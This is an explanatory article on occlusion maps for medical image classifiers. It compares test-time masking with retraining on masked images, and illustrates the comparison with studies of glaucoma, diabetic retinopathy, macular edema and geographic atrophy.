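# Occlusion-based importance maps in medical imaging: test-time masking, retraining on masked images, and how each can mislead

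## What is an occlusion map, and what does "important" mean?

An occlusion map shows, for each region of an image, how much a model's output or performance changes when that region is masked. Researchers use these maps to learn which parts of a scan or photograph are important when a model checks it for signs of disease. But "important" can have two meanings, and a map that is right about one may be quite wrong about the other.

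Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and ophthalmologists look for it mainly at the optic nerve head, the disc at the back of the eye where the nerve leaves. In photographs of the retina, they check whether the cup, a hollow in the middle of the disc, has grown as the rim of nerve tissue around it thins. A neural network can learn to detect glaucoma from the same photographs. In *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021) trained such networks on photographs from the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium and covered the optic nerve head with a black circle. Detection remained well above chance, even when the circle was more than twice as wide as the disc.

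One could interpret this as a finding about the model, which evidently had other information to use, or about glaucoma, which must leave traces in the retina beyond the nerve head. Testing these two claims requires separate experiments.

### Scores, test images and measures of performance

An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and returns a score for each possible label. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, one score between 0 and 1 is enough, with higher scores for images the model rates as more likely diseased. A threshold, often 0.5, turns the score into a yes or a no.

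Training sets the function's internal numbers, called weights. An algorithm repeatedly runs the training images through the model, compares the scores with the known diagnoses and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. Researchers use separate test images to measure how the model does on new patients, so the training set must contain nothing from the test patients. Hemelings and colleagues trained their glaucoma model on 9,541 photographs, used another 1,368 to monitor the training and tested the model on 2,643. They kept all photographs of one patient in the same group. Otherwise, because the clinic had two photographs of each eye, a test image could have had a near-duplicate in the training set, which would have made the model look better than it was.

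Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model labels correctly. It depends on the threshold, and it overstates how good a model is when the disease is rare. REFUGE, a public collection of 1,200 retinal photographs that the Leuven group used as an outside test, contains 120 with glaucoma. A model that labelled every eye healthy would reach 90 per cent accuracy on REFUGE while missing every case of glaucoma.

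Medical studies therefore often report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose two glaucoma patients have scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy people have 0.6 and 0.1. The patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a patient and a healthy person, so the AUC is 0.75. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 50 per cent, because the patient at 0.4 and the healthy person at 0.6 are misclassified. The choice of measure can change an occlusion map, because a mask that lowers every score by the same amount can greatly reduce accuracy without changing the AUC.

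Some models predict a quantity instead of a label. The Leuven group also trained networks to estimate the height of the cup as a fraction of the height of the disc, and for this they used R², the share of the variation in a measured quantity that a model's predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (variance of the true values)

A model that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0. On unmasked photographs, the Leuven network scored 0.77.

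### Two questions and two subtractions

Reliance is how much a particular trained model uses a region to tell cases apart. A hospital that has bought a glaucoma detector is asking about reliance when it wonders whether the detector responds to the optic nerve or to some quirk of the camera. Unique information is the information about the label that a region contains and the rest of the image does not. It depends on the disease and the images rather than on any particular model, though in practice one needs models to estimate it.

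Both have a formula. Write V(f, images) for the performance of a model f on a set of test images, measured by AUC, accuracy or R². The notation comes from Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*. Then

test-time drop = V(f, full images) − V(f, masked images)

retraining drop = V(f, full images) − V(g, masked images)

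Here f is a model trained on full images, and it stays fixed throughout the test-time drop. The retraining drop brings in g, a new model trained on images with the same region masked. (For a map of a single image, the model's score for that image usually takes the place of V in the test-time drop.)

The test-time drop and the retraining drop can disagree even when both are correct. For example, a disease might always leave two marks, one on the left of the image and one on the right, each sufficient for the diagnosis, and a model f might learn only the left one. The test-time drop is then large for the left mark and zero for the right, because f relies only on the left. The retraining drop is zero for both, because a new model can make the diagnosis from whichever mark remains.

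A little algebra gives the size of the disagreement:

test-time drop = retraining drop + [V(g, masked images) − V(f, masked images)]

In an invented example, f has an AUC of 0.90 on full images and 0.60 on masked images, and g has an AUC of 0.85 on masked images. The test-time drop is then 0.30 and the retraining drop is 0.05. The bracket is the remaining 0.25, which is what a model gains from having trained on masked images. Some of that gain may come from evidence that g learned to use and f ignored, and some from g's familiarity with the mask, which can distort the output of a model trained without it. The two drops alone don't show how much comes from each.

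The drop in score and the level that remains after masking measure different things. If g still scores 0.85 with the optic nerve head covered, the rest of the retina carries a good deal of information about glaucoma. The drop of 0.05 estimates what the nerve head adds to that information. The claim in the Leuven paper's title, that networks detect glaucoma beyond the disc, is based on the level.

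Statisticians make the same distinction for ordinary tables of data. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define "model reliance" as a fixed model's expected error after one variable has lost its link to the outcome, divided by its expected error before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that the error doubles. They call the comparison with a second model, fitted without the variable, "algorithm reliance". They point out that this measure does not show how much either model relies on the variable, because it compares two different models. They also stress that many models can predict about equally well while relying on different variables. A test-time map therefore describes only the model used to make it, and another model with the same AUC may have a different map.

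Williamson and colleagues define a variable's importance as the performance that the best possible predictor loses without that variable, because a valuable variable can look unimportant when one algorithm makes little use of it. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) still uses this definition. In practice, f and g only approximate the best possible predictor. Its drop in performance can never be negative, but a measured drop can be negative by chance. If g trains badly, the masked region will seem to hold more unique information than it does.

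### Distribution shift

A model's test performance is a fair guide only if the test images resemble the training images. A difference between the two is called distribution shift, and it can occur without masking. The Leuven glaucoma model had an AUC of 0.94 on photographs from its own clinic but 0.87 on REFUGE, where the patients are different and some of the photographs were taken with a different make of camera.

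Masking a trained model's inputs creates a distribution shift. For example, no unmasked training image has a black circle where the optic nerve should be. The model still returns a score for such an image, but it was never trained to score masked images correctly. If performance falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unusual input. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) argues that one cannot tell which without retraining, and Hemelings and colleagues gave the same reason for retraining their glaucoma models. The fill value, which replaces the hidden pixels, can also distort predictions systematically. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem as missingness bias.

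Retraining on masked images removes the mismatch between training and test images, since both now contain the black circle. But this tests the retrained model, g, whose performance is at best indirect evidence about the detector the hospital bought.

### When is a map wrong?

A false positive is a region that the map marks as important although its content does not help the model tell cases apart. For example, a black patch over an empty corner of a photograph would produce one if the patch itself disturbed the score. A false negative is a region that the map marks as unimportant although the model does use its content to tell cases apart. Both definitions concern what the model relies on. A reader who wants to know which regions hold unique information would need to judge errors by that instead, and a region marked correctly under one standard can be marked wrongly under the other. In the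 example of the two marks, a test-time map that highlights the left one is correct about what f relies on, but it would be wrong to read the map as showing that the left side of the image is indispensable for diagnosis.

An experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows how easily different measures of importance can be confused. They generated artificial cases with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and added a shared noise term to all 16. They then fitted a linear model and deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The fixed model's accuracy fell quickly, but with retraining, accuracy held until the deletions reached the four informative features. They concluded that, without retraining, a completely wrong ranking of features can look like a good one.

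That conclusion is fair about the information in the data, but more doubtful about what the model relied on. Because all 16 features share the noise, a linear model can use the 12 signal-free ones to estimate it and subtract it from the other four, and a least-squares fit will generally do so. The fixed model therefore very probably did rely on those 12 features, and its accuracy fell because it could no longer cancel the noise. A map that marked them would correctly show what the model used but mislead readers about where the signal is.

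### From the grey square to "true to the model"

Occlusion maps go back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which tested whether a trained classifier of everyday photographs relies on the object or just its surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and, without retraining the model, recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". The network had trained without grey squares, so the masked images introduced a distribution shift. Still, the new label named something that was in the picture, which is hard to explain if the square only confused the model.

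Fitting separate models without certain inputs is an older practice. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces it to work published in 2001 and groups it with occlusion and two dozen other methods that simulate removing a feature and measure the effect. These methods differ partly in how they remove the feature, a choice that set off a long argument over Shapley values. Shapley values divide a model's output among its inputs by averaging what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. Computing them requires deciding how to fill in the inputs not yet revealed. "Interventional" Shapley values fill these in without regard to the known inputs, which breaks the correlations between the two, while "observational" ones use values that fit the known inputs.

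Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that neither interventional nor observational values are the right choice in general. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no importance, while observational values gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model does use. Observational values could therefore mislead a loan applicant, since changing an input that the bank's model ignores doesn't change the prediction. On real loan data, resetting applicants' features to the average in the order of their interventional values cut the predicted risk of default much faster than using the order of their observational values. Observational values were better suited to a biologist looking for the genes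 that determine a drug response. In a simulated test with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined the response, they recovered more of those 40 genes from a model that tends to pick one gene out of a correlated group.

Not everyone accepts this division between observational and interventional values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that both have serious problems. Observational values require an additional model of how the inputs are related, and interventional values require running the model on inputs outside its training distribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists opposing recommendations from different researchers, and matches each kind of value to the question it answers.

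Test-time masking is about the model and, like other methods of that kind, has the problem of showing the model unfamiliar inputs. Retraining on masked images is about the data, but it treats duplicates differently from an observational Shapley value. If two regions carry exactly the same sign of disease, the observational value splits the credit between them, while retraining with one region masked at a time gives both of them zero. Splitting the credit is more useful for finding every place where a disease shows, while the zeros are more useful for deciding whether a scan could leave out one of the two regions.

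## How is a map made by masking a trained model's inputs?

The usual procedure slides a small patch across the image and scores the image again at every stop. For a single image, the steps are:

1. Run the full image through the model and note the score for the label of interest.
2. Cover a square patch in the top left corner with the fill value.
3. Run the masked image through the model and subtract the new score from the original one.
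4. Restore the hidden pixels, move the patch by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and score again. Repeat until the patch has visited the whole image.
5. Give each pixel the average difference over all the patch positions that covered it.

Write f(x) for the score of the full image x, and f(xₖ) for its score with the patch at position k. Then

drop at position k = f(x) − f(xₖ)

map value at a pixel = average drop over all positions k that cover the pixel

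Suppose the full image scores 0.90 and four overlapping mask positions cover a pixel, giving masked scores of 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. The drops are 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0, so the pixel's value is their average, 0.20.

Averaging matters because the patch doesn't cover all pixels equally often. If the stride is half the width of the patch, four positions cover a pixel in the middle of the image but only one covers a pixel in the corner. Adding up the drops would make the middle look up to four times as important as the corner, even if both mattered equally. Some variants do add them up. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, place masks mostly where the model is sensitive to small changes in the pixels, sum the results and rescale the total. A pixel can then get a high value partly because many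 masks covered it.

Their variant also measures how far masking shifts the network's internal features just before the final classification. Internal features and scores can depend on different parts of an image. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the strongest feature in a late layer responded to the text on a car, but the probability of the correct label was most sensitive to the wheel.

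### Reading the sign

With the formula above, a positive value means that hiding the region lowered the score, so the region's content seems to have counted as evidence for the label. A negative value means that hiding the region raised the score.

MONAI, an open-source library for medical imaging, doesn't follow this convention. It returns f(xₖ) itself, the score with the patch in place, so low values mark the important regions. Its documentation confusingly describes important regions as having "more negative" values, although by default the library converts the model's outputs to probabilities, which can't fall below zero. Someone who expects drops will read such a map backwards. Subtracting the whole map from f(x) converts it to drops, even after averaging, because f(x) is the same at every position.

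Zeiler and Fergus also plotted the remaining probability, so the Pomeranian's face is blue in their map. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) notes that each region's colour shows the result when that region is hidden. When a model predicts a quantity, researchers often record the rise in error instead, so high values mark important regions. For example, *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* (2026) divides fluid-flow data into four zones, sets one zone at a time to zero, and subtracts the original squared error from the new one.

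The map also depends on which label's score is measured. If a model gives a healthy eye a disease score of 0.05, masking can lower that score by at most 0.05, so a map of the drops will look almost blank whichever parts of the image the model uses. The score for "healthy" starts higher and can fall further, so a map of its drops can show more.

### What it costs

In a 512 × 512 pixel image, a 32 × 32 patch moved with a stride of 16 has (512 − 32)/16 + 1 = 31 positions in each direction, which makes 961 masked images. A test set of 4,765 images therefore requires about 4.6 million model runs. At an assumed speed of 1,000 images a second, these take about 76 minutes and involve no training.

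Running time depends mainly on the stride. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which describes a chest X-ray classifier that evaluates an image patch by patch, states that the running time for its own maps grows with the square of the ratio of image width to step size. The same is roughly true of occlusion. In the example, a stride of 32 needs 256 positions and about 20 minutes, while a stride of 8 needs 3,721 positions and almost five hours. A stride of one pixel would take nearly 13 days. Patch size hardly affects running time, since a 64-pixel patch with a stride of 16 still needs 841 positions.

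Three-dimensional scans take more computation because the patch becomes a block that also has to move through the slices. With the same patch width and stride, a 256-pixel square needs 225 positions and a 256-pixel cube needs 3,375. MONAI lets users restrict the map to a box around the organ of interest, which avoids most of the computation if the box is small.

Microscope slides are the extreme case because a slide of one billion pixels would need about 3.9 million mask positions at a stride of 16. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review with recommendations for models that read such slides, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) consider occlusion feasible only on selected parts of a slide.

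### One image or a whole test set

A map of one image shows how masking each region changes that image's score. It suits a doctor who wants to know why a particular patient's photograph scored 0.9. It doesn't need a confirmed diagnosis, but for that reason it can't show whether a region helps the model diagnose correctly.

A map for a whole test set uses the diagnoses. For each anatomical region, it shows how much the trained model's AUC or R² drops when the researcher hides that region in every test image.

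A patch at fixed pixel coordinates will not hide the same anatomy in every retinal photograph, because the optic nerve head lies on opposite sides of the macula in left and right eyes. Researchers can mirror the images or find the structure in each one, but they need to know which eye they are looking at. In *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images*, Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2023) used photographs that field workers took across India, about 11 per cent of which did not have a record of which eye they showed. The team trained one model to tell left eyes from right and another to tell which part of the retina the photograph was centred on.

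If the images line up, the same 4.6 million runs can produce both kinds of map. Grouping the scores by image gives 4,765 maps, and grouping them by patch position gives 961 masked AUCs, which make up one map for the test set.

The average of the single-image maps can miss a region that matters, so it can't replace the map of AUCs. Suppose two patients score 0.8 and 0.6, and two healthy people score 0.5 and 0.2, so the AUC is 1.0. If hiding a region lowers both patients' scores by 0.1 and raises both healthy people's scores by 0.1, the average change is zero. But the patient now at 0.5 scores below the healthy person now at 0.6, so the AUC falls to 0.75.

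Ignoring the sign of such changes stops them from cancelling. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) does this for models that detect depression from recordings of brain activity. It hides short stretches of the signal from each electrode, takes the absolute change in the score and combines the results across recordings and people to rank the electrodes. This can overstate an electrode's importance, since the electrode would rank as important even if hiding its signal lowered everyone's score equally and left the AUC unchanged.

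### Masking two views of the diabetic eye

Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting 1, 2 and 3 year emergent referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy*, masked the images in a whole test set to find which part of the retina their system used. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes, and "referable" disease is serious enough to send the patient to a hospital eye service. The system predicts who will develop referable disease, so the researchers excluded starting visits at which the eye already had it. They developed the system on 110,837 eyes from a screening programme in south-east London, with another 51,502 for preliminary training. They tested it on 27,996 other eyes from the same programme and 6,928 from the Birmingham area.

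Each eye had two photographs. One was centred on the macula, the part of the retina responsible for sharp central vision, and the other showed the nasal field, on the side towards the nose, which includes the optic nerve head. A separate network processed each photograph, and the system combined their features to make a prediction. Before any masking, it had these AUCs on the London test set, next to those of a model that used only patient details such as age, duration of diabetes and visual acuity:

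| Predicted outcome | Photographs: 1, 2 and 3 years | Patient details: 1, 2 and 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Referable retinopathy | 0.96, 0.90, 0.82 | 0.83, 0.76, 0.70 |
| Referable maculopathy | 0.83, 0.82, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.73, 0.71 |
| Either | 0.84, 0.82, 0.76 | 0.72, 0.73, 0.70 |

The researchers hid everything outside a circle in the photograph and shrank the circle from the full width of the image to nothing, in steps of a fifth of that width. They did this to the macular photograph while holding the nasal one constant, then did the reverse. They masked only during testing and computed a new AUC at each step. This took 11 settings in total, a tiny fraction of the number a sliding patch needs.

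Masking in rings produces a coarser map. Each step hides another ring while keeping the earlier ones hidden, so a fall in the AUC shows what that ring contributed when the model could see only the ring and the area inside it. The rings also differ in size. If the retina fills a circle as wide as the image, the first step hides 36 per cent of the retina and the last step only 4 per cent.

As the mask got closer to the macula, the AUC fell for maculopathy and for the combined outcome, and fell less for retinopathy. Masking the nasal photograph had little effect on any of the three outcomes. Nderitu and colleagues plot the masked AUCs as curves, with the patient-details model as a reference line, so readers can see when the masked photographs become less useful than a few facts about the patient.

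The team suggests that the centre of the macula may hold early signs of future disease that doctors can't yet see, since many of the eyes had no visible damage at the start. That is possible, but the macula should matter for maculopathy anyway, because the screening programme defines referable maculopathy by damage there, such as fatty deposits or tiny bulges in blood vessels near its centre. Any faint early damage would probably be in the same place. The combined outcome adds little independent support, because maculopathy was much more common than referable retinopathy and so accounts for most of the cases.

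The result for retinopathy is more interesting but less certain. In every group, fewer than 0.45 per cent of eyes developed it, so there were at most about 113 cases among the 25,154 London eyes in the one-year test. An AUC based on so few cases can shift noticeably by chance.

The nasal photograph is also not a reliable control, because the two photographs go to different networks, and one may be less sensitive to masks than the other. Masking the nasal photograph did little harm, but this doesn't show that the fall for the macula reflects lost evidence rather than disturbance from the mask itself. The article's main text doesn't include the fill value, which makes this harder to judge.

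The nasal photograph may still be informative even though masking it had little effect. In the Indian study, which detected existing retinopathy instead of predicting it, the system had an AUC of 0.985 with both photographs, 0.977 with only the macular one and 0.963 with only the one centred on the optic disc. Adding the optic disc photograph to the macular one raised the AUC by just 0.008, although the optic disc photograph was nearly as good by itself.

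Nunez do Rio and colleagues also compared showing only one region with hiding only that region. In the macular photograph, the vertical strip containing the optic disc gave an AUC of 0.85 by itself. Hiding just the disc left the AUC almost unchanged, at 0.97. They don't specify in the methods section whether they retrained the network for these tests.

### Patch size and stride

The patch size sets the scale of evidence the map can detect. Innani and colleagues warn that a large mask may remove several features at once, while a small one can amplify noise and give unstable results. A small mask may also hide too little of a spread-out pattern, a problem raised in the EEG study. In a retinal photograph, a patch the size of a tiny haemorrhage could leave most of an enlarged cup visible, and the score might barely move. A patch the size of the whole optic disc would cover the cup but couldn't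 show whether the model was using the cup, the rim or the vessels crossing them. No single size is right for both the haemorrhage and the cup, and Innani and colleagues recommend testing several.

Patch sizes in pixels also need converting to physical sizes. MONAI's default is 16 pixels in every direction. In a scan with pixels 1 millimetre wide and slices 5 millimetres apart, that is a block of 16 × 16 × 80 millimetres, which could span several organs. Users can set each dimension separately, and should for scans like this. Some researchers instead hide superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, so that the edge of the mask follows edges in the image.

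The stride determines how finely the map samples the image. When it equals the patch width, each pixel belongs to one patch and the map looks blocky. A lesion that straddles two patches may lose only half its area at a time and appear less important than one that fits inside a single patch. Smaller strides reduce this dependence on position, and averaging the scores where patches overlap smooths the map. The EEG study moved its 50-point window by 25 points for this reason.

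A smaller stride gives the map a finer grid, but the patch size still limits how sharp the map can be. With a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 16, each cell is 16 pixels wide, and away from the border its value averages four patches that together cover an area 48 pixels wide. The fine grid may make the map look more precise than it is.

### Fill values

The common fill values differ in how much of the original they remove:

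| Fill value | What goes into the patch | What can remain of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or another constant | One fixed value, such as black or grey | Nothing |
| Image average | The mean of the whole image | Almost nothing |
| Patch average | The mean of the hidden pixels | Overall brightness |
| Fade to zero | The original, darkened towards the centre | The outer pixels |
| Random pixels | Random values | Nothing |
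| Blur | A smoothed copy of the original | Large shapes and colours |
| Colour jitter | The original with altered colours | Shape and texture |
| Inpainting | Tissue continued from the surroundings | Nothing directly, though the new tissue may resemble the old |

According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues masked images with random pixels a year after Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square. MONAI can fill the masked region with a constant, either of the two averages, or the fade, and it also accepts a user's own function.

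The names of these options can mislead. MONAI's default fill, "gaussian", is the fade to zero, not a blur. Its "mean" options compute one number across all colour channels, so on an orange retinal photograph they insert grey instead of the average orange. Many systems rescale images so that the average pixel is close to zero, and a patch of zeros added after that step is a mid-range colour, not black.

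The effect of the fill also depends on the stride. MONAI's default patches overlap by a quarter, so a 16-pixel patch moves 12 pixels at a time. Because the fade is strong only near the centre of a patch, a point midway between four neighbouring centres never loses more than about a tenth of its brightness. A lesion a few pixels wide at that point could be almost unchanged by the masking and so look unimportant. More overlap or a constant fill would avoid this.

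For microscope slides, Innani and colleagues advise against masking with zeros or solid colours, which create patches unlike any real tissue and can distort the map. They recommend blurring the region, inpainting it from neighbouring tissue, or jittering its colour to imitate variation in the stain. They also recommend checking that the same regions stand out across hospitals, scanners and staining methods.

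The advice is sensible, but realistic fills may not fully hide a region. Blurring a gland may leave enough of its outline for the model to recognise, and changing the stain leaves its shape intact. If the score then stays the same, the model may not rely on the gland, or the fill may have failed to hide it. Colour jitter tests only whether the model depends on a region's colour, not whether it depends on the region at all. A solid patch hides the gland but may affect the score in other ways. Making one map with a solid fill and another with a realistic one at least shows which regions of the map depend on the choice.

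## Why retrain on masked images, and what does it cost?

Retraining on masked images is meant to separate the effect of losing a region from the effect of an unfamiliar mask. Hooker and colleagues built ROAR ("remove and retrain") on this idea. They argue that a fill value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. A person knows to ignore a black patch on a retinal photograph, but a network trained without such patches processes it like any other dark shape.

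### Deleting 90 per cent of the pixels

Their most striking evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the average colour and tested a standard network, ResNet-50, with and without retraining:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 76.68% |
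| Full | 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced | 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

The test-time drop is 76.2 percentage points and the retraining drop is 13.2. A new network trained on the remaining tenth of the pixels still got most of the images right, so the test-time drop alone would give the false impression that the missing pixels held nearly everything the task requires.

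The new network gained the other 63.0 points by training on masked images, but the unfamiliar fill does not explain all of that gain. The new network also learned to recognise objects from scattered dots, which the old one had never needed to do. Hooker and colleagues claim only that a large drop without retraining might come from distribution shift.

The gap may also be much smaller for the masks that medical studies use. Neighbouring pixels tend to look alike, so a random tenth of them still gives a coarse picture of the whole image, whereas a solid circle over the optic nerve head hides that region completely. The ImageNet result shows that the two drops can differ enormously, but not how much they differ for a given region in a given type of scan.

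*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) gives another reason to distrust results obtained without retraining. The paper tests whether pixels with large gradients, meaning those where a tiny change strongly affects the score, are the ones that distinguish the categories. Without retraining, the gradients of normally trained models failed this test in ResNets but passed it in multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks. The researchers suspected that varying amounts of distribution shift caused the difference, so they used retraining for their main results. That is a reasonable precaution, although gradients could also be better guides in some networks than in others.

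### What the 16-feature test adds

The artificial test with 16 features, only four of them informative, also shows a weakness of retraining. Hooker and colleagues generated each case x and its label y as follows:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

y = 1 if z > 0, otherwise 0

Here z is the signal, η is the noise that all the features share, and ε is a little extra noise. The lists a and d each contain 16 fixed numbers. Only the first four numbers in a are nonzero, so only the first four features carry the signal, at roughly a tenth of the strength of the shared noise.

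Because those four all carry the same z, a new model can often predict from whichever of them remain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is removed, so they delete larger and larger fractions of the input and look for a sudden drop. Medical studies that enlarge a mask step by step partly guard against this problem, but studies that hide one small region at a time do not.

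### From ranking explanations to testing regions

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR to rank explanation methods, which give every pixel of an image an importance value. For each method, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trained new networks from scratch and measured their accuracy. A better method should pick pixels that matter more, so replacing them should lower accuracy more.

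Three widely used methods were worse than random selection at identifying important pixels. After retraining on ImageNet images with 90 per cent of the pixels removed, accuracy was 66.75 per cent for plain gradients, 68.20 per cent for integrated gradients and 70.38 per cent for guided backpropagation, compared with 63.53 per cent when pixels were removed at random. All three had appeared to work when tested without retraining. A method that averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image lowered accuracy to 11.09 per cent.

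This took 540 modified datasets:

18 ranking methods × 5 fractions of pixels × 2 versions × 3 image collections = 540

The experiment used 540 pairs of training and test sets, with either the highest-ranked pixels removed or only those pixels kept. Training five networks for each pair required 2,700 training runs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* rates ROAR among the more defensible tests of an explanation, but notes that the computation it requires has limited it to small-scale use.

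Medical studies have adopted ROAR's retraining but changed how the mask is chosen. In ROAR, an explanation method picks different pixels to mask in each image. Hemelings and colleagues, who cite ROAR as the model for their method, instead hid the same part of the eye in every photograph. This tests how important that region is rather than how good an explanation method is.

Some later criticism of ROAR therefore matters less for fixed regions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by their ROAR scores alone, partly because the scores depend on how abruptly a method's importance values change from pixel to pixel. That reason doesn't apply to a fixed region, such as a circle centred on the optic disc, because it has no importance values. The paper also warns that the structure of the data affects the results, and that warning still applies.

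### How to test a region by retraining

The procedure for one region is:

1. Locate the region in every image and choose a fill value.
2. Mask the region in the training, validation and test images alike.
3. Train a new model from the same starting point as the model for full images.
4. Repeat both trainings with several random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the images.
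5. Test each model on images like those it trained on, average the results over the seeds and subtract to get the retraining drop.

Locating the region can mean losing some images. The Leuven team's software found no optic disc in 1.8 per cent of the photographs, and the team left these out. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) masked chest X-rays using automatically drawn lung outlines and excluded images whose outlines scored too low on a quality check. Any image excluded from the masked set has to be excluded from the full set too, or the subtraction will compare different sets of patients.

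Validation images need to be masked too because they influence training. Sourget and colleagues stopped training when performance on these images no longer improved, and the Leuven team used them to decide when to make smaller adjustments to the weights. If the validation images were unmasked, these decisions would be based on images unlike those used to test the new model.

The model trained on masked images can start from random weights, as in ROAR, or from weights pretrained on ImageNet, as in the Leuven study. Either is fair if the full-image model started the same way. Starting from the finished full-image model would be unfair, because the new model would get extra training and its weights would already be fitted to the region that is now hidden.

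The training settings are harder to get right. Sourget and colleagues used the same settings for every version of a dataset, which is simple and takes less compute. But settings that suit full images may suit masked ones less well, which would exaggerate the drop in performance. The alternative is to try the same list of settings on every version and keep the best for each, which multiplies the number of training runs.

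There is no standard number of repeats. The Leuven team trained each glaucoma model three times, but each cup-size model only once because its test set was larger. Sourget and colleagues trained five models per version, each on a different four-fifths of the training data, so their results vary with the data as well as by chance. They counted one version as better than another only if the difference was statistically significant in at least three of the five comparisons.

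### Growing circles around the fovea

A study of diabetic macular edema shows what retraining on masked images can reveal with only a few masks. The disease makes the macula swell and can damage sight when the swelling reaches the fovea, the small pit at its centre. Doctors confirm it with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the retina in cross-section, but screening programmes usually have only flat photographs. In *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict the OCT result from the photograph. They counted an eye as diseased if its retina was at least 250 micrometres thick at the centre of the fovea.

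The team developed the network on 6,039 photographs from a hospital in Bangkok and tested it on 1,033 photographs of other patients there, where it had an AUC of 0.89. At a threshold where it detected 85 per cent of the diseased eyes, it correctly identified 80 per cent of the others as disease-free. Three retinal specialists detected a similar share, 82 to 85 per cent, but correctly identified only 45 to 50 per cent of the others. The network was evidently extracting more information from the photographs than the specialists were, and the team wanted to know where in the photographs that information was.

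Eye specialists marked the fovea and the optic disc by hand in every photograph. The team then blacked out everything outside a circle around one of these points, and trained and tested a separate model for each circle size. The radius ranged from 0.05 to 2.5 times the diameter of the optic disc.

A circle centered on the fovea with a radius of 0.25 disc diameters, a quarter of the optic disc's area, gave an AUC of 0.75. At a radius of one disc diameter, the AUC was above 0.85, close to the result for the whole photograph. For circles centered on the optic disc, the AUC didn't pass 0.8 until the radius reached 2.5 disc diameters.

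The fovea normally lies about two and a half disc diameters from the centre of the optic disc, so the largest circle around the disc probably included much of the macula. The AUC for that circle may therefore depend heavily on the macula, so it is weak evidence of useful signs near the disc.

The fovea's importance is unsurprising, because the disease is defined by the thickness of the retina there. The more useful finding is that a model that saw only the area within one disc diameter of the centre of the macula did almost as well as one that saw the whole photograph. Screeners look for fatty deposits in this same area, so the specialists probably struggled less because they looked in the wrong place than because the deposits are a poor sign of swelling.

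Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that their model mainly uses the area around the fovea. But the circles show only that this area contains enough information for a new model, separate from the one they proposed for screening. They also never hid the fovea while leaving the rest visible, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of that information is unique to that area.

### Removing a region and keeping only that region

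Cluceru, Anegondi and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Clinical Insights From Deep Learning–Based Geographic Atrophy Progression Prediction*, did both. Geographic atrophy is an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration in which patches of dead retina slowly spread. The team trained networks to predict how fast the patches would grow, using images of the retina's natural glow from 1,041 patients, and tested them on another 255 patients. They divided each image into the lesion, a 500-micrometre rim around it, and the background.

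They measured performance by r², the squared correlation between predicted and observed growth. Unlike R², it doesn't penalise predictions that are consistently too high or too low. With the full image, r² was 0.44.

| Region | r² with the region hidden | r² with only that region visible |
|---|---|---|
| Rim | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Lesion | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Background | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The rim ranks as the most important region both when it is hidden and when it is the only region shown, which makes medical sense because its tissue is the next at risk of dying. But hiding it lowered the score by only 0.03, while the rim alone scored 0.37. Most of its information about future growth must therefore also be available elsewhere in the image.

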